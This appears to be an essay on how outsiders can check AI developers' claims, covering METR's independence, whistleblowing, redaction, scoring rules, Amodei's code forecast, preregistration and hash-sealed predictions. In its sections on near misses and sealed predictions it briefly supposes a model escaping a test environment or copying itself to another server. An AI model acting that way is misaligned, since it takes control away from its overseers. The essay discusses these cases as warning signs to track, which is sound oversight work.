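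*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, lacks any authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or relatives, partners or housemates there, but not those with friends there.

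The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. The criticism of its independence is weaker, because METR has published disagreements with Anthropic. It rejected the reasoning of the February report and disputed the public wording of the August one, both on a question where Anthropic had good commercial reasons to want agreement. A reviewer can be close to a company and still be candid about it, although outsiders cannot know what a more distant reviewer would have added.

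### Audits, whistleblowers and the chance of detection

Reviewers and employees can each catch a false claim. If a review catches 30% of false claims and employees independently expose 30%, together they catch 51%, because a false claim escapes only when both miss it (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). In the earlier worked example, adding the second source of detection would lower the stake needed to deter the dishonest developer from about $417 million to about $245 million.

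Anthropic has rules that could help with both. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the responsible scaling officer. The company promises not to retaliate and not to use non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover substance, so a misleading risk report would pass if the company had followed those procedures.

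In July, Anthropic also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full risk report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, citing growth and the need to protect sensitive material. If each of 200 readers independently had a 1% chance of exposing a false statement, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%. With 20 readers it would be 18%. Employees don't decide independently, since they hold shares in the same company and tend to trust the same colleagues, so the true figure for 200 may be far lower. Still, 200 readers would probably provide most of the benefit of wider distribution, if they include people who know the underlying data well enough to notice an error.

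The two sources of detection can also fail together, because an error or omission in the company's own data could mislead both the employees and the reviewers. METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with its staff. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. The laboratory in the rewritten cyberattack claim avoids this problem by running its own tests. An evaluator who could do the same with unreleased models would raise the chance of detection much more than a second reader of the same files would.

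### Redaction against disclosure

METR could share its highest-level conclusions in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as Brinsa reports, but defended them for similar reasons, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive.

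There is a serious safety argument for redaction. If the danger is that AI progress is accelerating, a public account of how one company accelerated could make it worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could help malicious actors, and it presents access for evaluators as the alternative to publishing everything. Companies may also refuse any access without a right to redact. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not exist otherwise, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing a good deal that it had no duty to disclose, some of it alarming.

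However, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redactions covered the parts of the argument that readers most need to test. Cotra observes that METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration mainly to AI are missing, which bears directly on whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz observes that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, which bears directly on what happens next. A developer hiding embarrassing data would give the same reason as one protecting useful trade secrets, so the company's explanation for the redactions can't settle the matter unless somebody else can confirm it.

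METR can confirm some of the redacted evidence, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Mowshowitz remarks that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is somewhat reassuring because the hidden evidence apparently swayed people who started out doubtful. A second evaluator with the same access would be a better safeguard, because the public could then see whether two groups draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let people whom Anthropic did not choose see the evidence.

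The argument for secrecy is also much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could clearly help a competitor. But competitors would have learned almost nothing from the central estimate in the private August report, except that Anthropic was a little below two and thought it might be above two. For the public, that estimate was the most important number in the discussion, and by November METR had published one very close to it.

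## Public forecasts that are scored later

If Anthropic had published a probability in August that AI had already doubled its pace of progress, outsiders could have scored that probability as better evidence came in. Scoring compares the forecast with what happened, so nobody has to guess at the company's motives. Under some scoring formulas, a forecaster gets its best expected score only by announcing what it actually believes. Unless somebody adds a bet, the stake is reputation, because a developer with a bad record should find it harder to get people to believe its next forecast.

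### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can meet this standard without being informative. If ten of twenty possible events happen, a forecaster that said 50% for each is perfectly calibrated but has given the public no idea which ten to expect.

The Brier score also depends on how informative the forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

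Suppose a developer privately believes there is a 30% chance that its models will reach some ability this year, but announces 80% to impress investors. If the event happens, the forecast's score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If not, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. Given its private belief, the developer should expect a score of 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. If it had announced 30%, it would expect 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

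For any belief p and announcement q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The developer can't change the first term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second term is the square of the misstatement and is zero only when q equals p. A formula that gives the best expected score only for an honest forecast is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural formulas lack this property. If the score were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same developer would expect 0.42 for honestly announcing 30% and 0.30 for announcing 0%, so it would do best by calling the event impossible.

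The logarithmic score is also proper. It depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty, in bits, is the number of times one would have to halve 100% to reach that probability, so it is one bit for a probability of 50% and two bits for 25%. In the example, the developer expects a penalty of about 0.88 bits if it is honest and 1.72 if it exaggerates.

The two rules differ most on unlikely events. If one developer puts the chance of a catastrophic accident at one in a thousand, another puts it at one in a million, and the accident happens, their Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.998 and 0.999998. Their logarithmic penalties are about 10 bits and 20 bits, which better reflects how much worse the second forecast was. But the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes a developer's total penalty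 permanently infinite.

### When the gain outweighs the score

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting the probability it believes. A developer also cares about money. Suppose each extra percentage point of announced probability brings it $2 million through cheaper capital and easier hiring. If it believes the probability is 30% but announces 80%, it gains $100 million and worsens its expected Brier score by 0.25. The exaggeration therefore pays unless a full point on the Brier scale costs the developer more than $400 million.

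Even at exactly $400 million per Brier point, the developer does better by misstating its forecast. It could announce 55% and gain $50 million, while adding only 0.0625 to its expected score at a cost of $25 million, which leaves it $25 million ahead. Because the expected penalty grows with the square of the misstatement, small misstatements cost very little, and a developer with anything to gain will shade its forecast slightly. A Brier point would have to cost $2 billion to limit the misstatement to five percentage points in this example.

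A bad Brier score carries no automatic penalty for a developer, so any penalty depends on how audiences respond. They have to look up the record, agree on the score, and still have something to withhold from the developer by the time the forecast is scored. An investor who bought shares because of a forecast may not mind that it was wrong if the share price has since risen.

### Amodei's forecast about code

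The best-known test of this kind of reputation began on 10 March 2025, when an interviewer asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program was for, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

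Earlier in the same conversation, Amodei said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years. That forecast would be very hard to judge. He gave no probability for his forecast about code, which would come due first, and didn't say whose code he meant.

After about six months, reporters at The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys suggesting that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, meaning the software people use.

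Amodei saw it differently. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected his later statements. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked if that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

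In early 2026 Amodei restated the forecast to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, as one about "lines of code", a phrase he hadn't used the previous March. He said it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had heard him predict that 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary. That complaint was fair, because his original remarks left programmers plenty to do. But after the deadline had passed, he narrowed a forecast about "the code" to one about the code at some companies.

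Redwood Research thought the forecast had probably failed, even on the charitable reading that it applied only to Anthropic. Redwood estimated from public statements and private conversations with employees that AI wrote about half of the lines of code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. The company's figure would be closer to 90% than to 50% if it included all useful code, even single-use scripts.

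Later figures depend just as heavily on the definition. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reported that the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", while a company spokesperson said 70% to 90%. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a measured share of more than 80% of merged code. According to a footnote, the figure of 90% or more quoted by the company's leaders includes scripts and experimental code. The footnote also describes the measured figure as conservative, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's contributions and the remainder includes files that no human wrote.

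| What counts as "the code" | Date of the figure | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production code everywhere | About September 2025 | 20–25% | Claude, asked by The Information |
| Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub | January 2026 | About 29% | Study in *Science*, reported by Nolan |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
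| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |

### What a resolution criterion would have settled

In March 2025, Amodei could have prevented most of this dispute by forecasting that, by 10 September, AI would write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase, as measured by the company's own published count. On Redwood Research's estimate, that forecast would have failed by a wide margin. A forecast about all the world's code would have failed by more, and one about a few teams at Anthropic would have come true. Amodei would have had to choose which code his forecast covered before he knew which choice would make it come true.

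Redwood Research drafted a fuller criterion after the fact. It would count code that employees committed during ordinary work and exclude code that models produce as training data or during training. It would also count AI-written code that nobody would otherwise have written, as long as it was the kind of work people at the company sometimes do.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's forecast after a year, having expected to laugh at it. The blog concluded that he wasn't exactly right, but that AI probably did by then generate at least 90% of new lines. It objected that much of this code was for programs that wouldn't have existed otherwise. If people write as many lines as before and AI adds nine times as many, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced nobody's work. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense" because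 the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. A resolution criterion would have settled whether the forecast came true, but not whether it was worth making. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, an engineer's productivity would less than double.

A forecast needs a probability as well as a criterion before anyone can score it. Redwood Research took Amodei's words to imply about a 65% chance within six months. On that reading, a miss gives him a Brier score of 0.42 and a logarithmic penalty of 1.5 bits. A sceptic who had said 20% would score 0.04 and 0.3 bits. Well-calibrated 65% forecasts miss 35% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence against Amodei's judgement and almost none against his honesty.

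His handling of the miss is better evidence. Redwood Research was more troubled by his words "absolutely true" than by the forecast, and concluded that outsiders shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements, even on simple factual questions. It did trust specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, because more safeguards prevent falsehoods there. This is roughly how reputation should work as a stake, with readers discounting one channel and not the whole company. Few investors seem to have done the same. The funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion came five months after the deadline, and buyers had little reason to object to a forecast that was several months too early.

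### How forecasters have fared since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups, including his own, with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb was that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

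Most of Todd's numbers come from a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who all answer the same questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (a recent month's sales times twelve) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Todd was more bullish than most but predicted a best score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. The best score had reached 94% by September.

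The largest miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

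These results weaken the assumption that a forecaster with a motive to exaggerate must be less accurate than one without. Company leaders' access to unreleased models may have outweighed their bias. But Todd's ranking is less solid than his individual numbers. The leaders mostly made loose public remarks rather than answering the panel's questions, so the groups can't be compared directly. All the forecasts also cover the same period of unusually fast progress, in which anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would look accurate. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and that he had often forecast something between it and the slower one.

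Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reviewed a survey with a better design but a narrower group of respondents. The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict results for the end of 2025. Everyone answered the same questions, and the resolution criteria were fixed beforehand. Respondents came mainly through the Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

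| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
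| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks and within about 13 points on two others, but it underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

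Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own published risk ratings during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to show that the group forecasts badly, but they concern danger, where the public most needs good forecasts.

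### Which forecasts reach the scoreboard

Most of the predictions about 2025 in Taylor's yearly review overestimated AI, which seems to contradict Todd. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also looks bad for optimists, with one hit among five settled forecasts and Amodei's listed as a miss. But both draw on striking public statements, and Taylor notes that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to impress. Todd's panel had to answer every question it was given, so cautious people made forecasts too.

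A developer that chooses its own forecasts can publish only those that make it look good. It can also pad its record with ten forecasts of 95% on near-certain events, each earning a Brier score of about 0.0025, where 0 is perfect. An outsider could prevent this by asking every developer the same questions on the same day, publishing any refusals to answer, and comparing scores only on shared questions.

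Vague wording lets a forecaster avoid a score. Taylor could only mark Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025 as "mostly false", because models do some things far better than people and others worse. Anthropic's official forecast has a similar weakness. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If a model could prove famous theorems but not run a laboratory, supporters and critics of the forecast would both claim to have been right.

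Even precise forecasts can be hard to grade overall. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped write. They first found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. The original figure averaged over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead would have raised it to 75%, and taking their median would have raised it to 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the less flattering method, but a developer grading its own forecasts might choose a more flattering one.

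Detecting exaggeration also takes many forecasts. Suppose a developer announces 80% for events that really have a 60% chance. Each event that happens favours the 80% figure by 4 to 3, and each event that fails to happen favours the 60% figure by 2 to 1. After five forecasts, three of which come true, the evidence favours 60% by only 1.7 to 1. After thirty, 18 of which come true, it favours 60% by about 23 to 1. A developer that made one checkable forecast every three months would need more than seven years to build up that record, and longer if the outcomes were correlated. Even deliberate efforts to produce questions don't yield a score for every question. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI, and by June 2023 only 69 had resolved unambiguously.

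### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as is true of weather forecasts, but a developer's warning can prevent what it predicts. If Anthropic had put a 30% chance on a major attack through the software flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit, and no attack had come, the forecast might have been too high, or the warning might have persuaded companies to fix the flaws in time. Conditional forecasts help somewhat. The developer could give one probability of an attack if companies fix the flaws by June and another if they don't. The adjudicator would score only the forecast whose condition was met, so the other would go unscored even if it was reckless.

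Developers can also steer the result towards their forecast. A company that has predicted 90% AI-written code can tell its engineers to use AI for everything, and Redwood Research suspected that Anthropic's staff were already using AI partly to learn how to use it and to test their own product. OpenAI had even more control in the AI Digest survey, because it assigned the risk ratings that the forecasters were trying to predict. A fourth question in the survey, on the danger of AI that persuades people, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. A forecast about a developer's conduct or ratings therefore needs an outside measurement, or at least a rule for what happens if the developer stops measuring.

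### Rare disasters

Scoring works worst for the claims that matter most. Suppose one developer puts the annual risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, a critic puts it at 5%, and a neutral observer has no reason at first to prefer either. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance if the developer is right and a 95% chance if the critic is. It therefore favours the developer by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042 to 1. For the evidence to reach 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, this factor has to multiply up over n quiet years:

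(0.99/0.95)ⁿ ≥ 20, so n ≥ ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 72.6

That means 73 years without a catastrophe. Even if the true risk is 1%, the chance of going that long without one is only 48%. A single catastrophe would favour the critic by 5 to 1 and cancel the evidence from about 39 catastrophe-free years, but the public would have to suffer the catastrophe to get that evidence. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

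The prospect of a bad score also does little to keep the developer honest in the meantime. If it believes the risk of a catastrophe is 5% but announces 1%, it adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to its expected Brier score each year. At $400 million per full point, the expected penalty is $640,000 a year, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

Pooling several companies' records would in theory shorten the wait, since ten companies accumulate 73 company-years in a little over seven years. But the companies use similar methods and may share the same undiscovered flaw. Their models also change every few months, so a decade of safe operation with weak systems is little evidence that a strong one is safe.

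### Scoring the warning signs instead

The usual remedy is to forecast things that happen earlier and more often. Redwood Research asked Anthropic for predictions three to twelve months ahead, with clear resolution criteria. These could cover, for example, which software tasks AI will complete unaided and how much it will speed up the company's engineers. Redwood thought this especially important because Anthropic was forecasting transformative AI within 16 months, and readers shouldn't have to wait that long to learn that the forecast was not on track.

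For danger claims, the warning signs could be near misses, such as a model getting out of a test environment or an outsider defeating a safeguard. Suppose a serious near miss occurs in 10% of quarters if the annual risk of catastrophe is 1%, and in 50% of quarters if it is 5%. Each quarter without a near miss then favours the 1% figure by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Six such quarters in a row, or 18 months, take the evidence past 20 to 1, which would take 73 years if the only evidence were the absence of a catastrophe.

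Nearly all of that gain comes from the assumed link between near misses and catastrophes. If near misses occur in 10% of quarters at the lower risk and 12% at the higher, the wait grows to more than 33 years. The score can't test the link, because only catastrophes could show how closely the two are related, so a developer could forecast near misses perfectly for years and still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe.

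In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, with no statistically significant difference. As Epoch AI points out, two people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean for the world, so a year of good benchmark data may not settle their disagreement. The useful warning signs are those to which the two sides give clearly different probabilities. If a developer says there is a 10% chance of a serious near miss next quarter and its critics say 50%, the result will favour one side by at least 1.8 to 1. If both say 30%, the result will affect their scores equally, but it can't show which side is right about the catastrophe.

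## Predictions registered or sealed in advance

A developer that forecasts the results of its own tests can look at the results before making the forecast. It can also run a test several ways and report only the result that suits it. Suppose a model is slightly too dangerous to pass a safety test, but has a 10% chance of passing by luck under each set-up. If the developer tries 20 set-ups with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one pass is 88%. Outsiders would see only a forecast of "safe" and a matching result.

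A developer registers a prediction by filing it, with a date and a plan for testing it, before anyone knows the result. Someone other than the developer vouches for the date. The plan fixes the test and the method of analysis, so the developer can't choose between set-ups later. The developer also agrees to publish the result, even if it is embarrassing. Amodei's forecast about code had a trustworthy date because he made it in public, but it had no test plan and no commitment to publish the result.

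Horton and colleagues doubted that registration would help when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the low cost is a reason to register. When experiments were expensive, few people could afford to repeat one until it gave the result they wanted. Cheap experiments remove that limit, so registration has to provide one. The same reasoning applies to developers, which can rerun an automated safety test overnight.

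### Registering a model evaluation

The developer should register before training starts, because afterwards it may already have seen an early version of the model attempt the test. It describes the training run it is planning, since a prediction for one model may not suit a much larger one. Then it lodges its predicted score, the danger rating it expects, the effort it will put into drawing out the model's abilities, the threshold and its planned response. After training, it freezes the model, runs the test and publishes the result beside the prediction. The record for a test of hacking ability might look like this, with invented numbers:

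| Entry | Lodged before training | Published after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 200 exploit-writing tasks | 35%, with an 80% chance of a score between 20% and 50% | 58% |
| Danger rating | 10% chance of "high" | "High" |
| Effort | 50 attempts per task, after four engineers spend three weeks improving prompts and tools | 50 attempts per task, after four weeks of improvements |
| Threshold | "High" starts at 50% | Unchanged |
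| Planned response | Only vetted security teams get access | Only vetted security teams have access |

The effort entry matters because a developer can get a low score by not trying very hard. A model that solves a task in 2% of attempts will probably fail a single attempt and look harmless, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The threshold and response entries stop a developer that is surprised by a score of 58% from deciding afterward that the danger starts at 60%.

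*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires developers to state what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for describing evaluations, records whether the evaluators published a design, including how they would choose the tasks, before they built the test.

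In the invented record, the developer missed its forecast and took a week longer than planned, but neither is misconduct. A well-calibrated 80% range misses one time in five, and readers can judge whether the extra week mattered. Plans often change, and a registry can allow for this by dating each change and keeping the original visible.

Li (2026) followed this procedure for a small model in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*. Li registered four criteria on OSF, a public registry for research plans, at 00:36 UTC on 1 October 2026. At 15:31 the same day, Li filed an amendment to cover the version intended for release, which had not yet made any test predictions. Li froze that version the next day, then tested it and printed the results beside the criteria. Li also disclosed that this was the second use of the same test questions. *When Model Rankings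 Move Without Model Change* (2026) also discloses in its registration that three of the training runs in one experiment already existed and that ten came later.

A dishonest developer could run an experiment first, then register the result as a "prediction". *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to rule this out, which is to register a test for models that don't exist yet. Its protocol, registered on 25 March 2026, set rules for which future models would count and made the first eligible release the confirmatory test. That release was xAI's Grok 4.20. The paper labels its analyses of five later models exploratory. A developer that registers its predictions before training a model gets much the same protection, and an outside evaluator could register one test for the next model from every company.

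*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI research venues should require researchers to register their plans in advance, which they don't currently do. It acknowledges that researchers who register their plans report more stress and longer projects. A frontier developer might lose less time, because training takes months and the developer can finish the paperwork before it ends.

A more serious difficulty is that tests become outdated, which is why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model mostly reached the top of the company's existing benchmarks, so they looked for unknown flaws in real software instead. A developer could have correctly predicted near-perfect scores on the old benchmarks and still told the public very little about how dangerous the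 model was. Registering at least one test that the developer expects the model to fail would make it possible to detect when a model is more capable than predicted.

### Sealing a sensitive prediction

Developers have a commercial reason not to publish predictions before training. Competitors could infer from a predicted score how much computing power the next model will use or how much the company's methods have improved. A developer can avoid this by sealing the prediction, which keeps the text secret until the developer reveals it. Anyone can then check that the developer hasn't altered it.

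A developer can seal a prediction with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a modern function, no one knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash. The developer adds a long random string to the prediction, hashes the two together and publishes only the hash. On the opening date, it publishes the prediction and the random string. Anyone can then hash them again and check that the result matches the published hash.

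The random string prevents guessing. If the sealed text were just "The model will score 35%", a competitor could hash that sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the one that matches the published hash in a fraction of a second. With 256 random bits added, the competitor would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ strings for each number, which is impossible in practice.

In April 2026, Anthropic used hashes to support a danger claim about Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws. It said more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes of some of the reports and exploits, and promised to release each document within 135 days of telling those responsible for the software. The documents described existing flaws rather than predictions, but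 hashes can seal predictions in the same way.

A matching hash proves that the text existed when the hash appeared and has not changed since. It doesn't show whether the text was any good (Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their files "could be empty"), whether the developer believed its prediction, or whether it sealed other predictions as well.

The date of a sealed prediction is only as reliable as whoever recorded it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hashes for software flaws, and explains there that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed a hash. That discrepancy matters little for a flaw that has been in a program for 16 years, but a few days can separate a forecast from a report of something the developer has already seen. An outside registry should therefore receive and date the hash of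 a forecast.

### Eight sealed texts, one of them right

Suppose a developer wants to look prescient about three yes-or-no questions: whether its next model will score above 50% on a hacking test, whether the model will be able to copy itself to another server, and whether a rival will match it within six months. The answers can combine in eight ways. The developer writes a confident prediction for each combination and seals each one by posting its hash in a different place. One prediction will be right whatever happens, and the developer reveals that one without mentioning the other seven.

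The cryptography correctly shows that the revealed text existed beforehand, but the reveal carries no information about the developer's foresight, because the developer was certain to have a correct text to show. A skilled forecaster who is right 80% of the time on each question gets all three right only 51% of the time (0.8³), while a developer who seals every possible combination of answers always has a perfect result to reveal. An observer who can't see how many texts were sealed should therefore count a perfect result as evidence of trickery over skill, by about 2 to 1. Covering ten questions would take 1,024 texts, which a short program could write and hash in under a second.

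The simplest way to stop a developer from sealing many predictions and revealing only the correct one is to count them publicly. Each sealed prediction gets a number in a single register, which shows the question and hides only the answer. Readers who see eight entries on the same three questions will know not to be impressed when one is right. If the questions were hidden too, the developer could say that the other seven were about something else. The register also needs a rule that hashes posted anywhere else earn no credit.

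Compulsory opening dates also expose the wrong predictions. If all eight texts are opened on the same day, everyone can see that they contradict one another. A developer could still claim to have lost the random string needed to open an entry, so every unopened entry should count as a failed prediction.

A third party can also hold the texts and random strings from the start. It can then reject a second prediction on the same question, and open the entries itself if the developer refuses or goes out of business. It can also read them immediately, which is important for danger claims because a sealed warning doesn't help the public until somebody opens it. A government institute that received a developer's forecast of a highly capable hacking model could start preparing months before release. But the developer would have to trust the institute not to leak the text, and each additional holder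 makes a leak more likely.

Anthropic's ledger already has some of these features. It listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026, and withdrawn entries stay in the list with their hash and date. Anthropic reveals the details in stages. It first publishes only the hash and date, then names the affected project when the disclosure period ends. But that period begins when Anthropic reports the flaw, so an entry has no disclosure date if Anthropic never reports its flaw. The company had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November, and says human review limits how fast it can report them. A register of forecasts would instead need to set a calendar date for disclosing each entry.

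Selective reveal is also less of a concern for software flaws than for yes-or-no forecasts, where a developer can seal both answers and later reveal only the correct one. Nobody can seal a description of every possible flaw, and once a report is open, an engineer can run the attack to see whether it works.

### What developers have predicted before training

OpenAI made an early registered prediction with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it forecast the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. Loss is the logarithmic penalty used to score forecasts, averaged over the model's guesses at the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, which had used at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's computing power:

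L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is computing power, b is negative, and c is the loss that remains no matter how much computing power a developer adds. The forecast was highly accurate.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also registered predictions of the model's performance on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It used only information it had before training began, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very close for the third-easiest group, which the report plots, and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

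This was a real test of foresight, but outsiders learned about the prediction and the result from the same document. They had to take OpenAI's word for when it made the prediction, and couldn't tell whether it had made others that failed. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI also said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

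The clearest examples of predictions registered in advance in 2025 and 2026 come from Marin, an open project with about ten staff at the nonprofit Open Athena. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team registers a forecast before each big run and streams the run live, so anyone can see whether the loss reaches its target. Frontier developers do not appear to have published comparable predictions and results for their main models in those years.

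| Model | What Marin predicted | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model, 25 billion parameters | Final loss, from runs with 1/300 of the computing power | Within 0.2% |
| 129 billion parameters | Loss of 2.252 | Within 1%, on the better side |
| Snowball, 67 billion parameters | Final loss | Within 1% |

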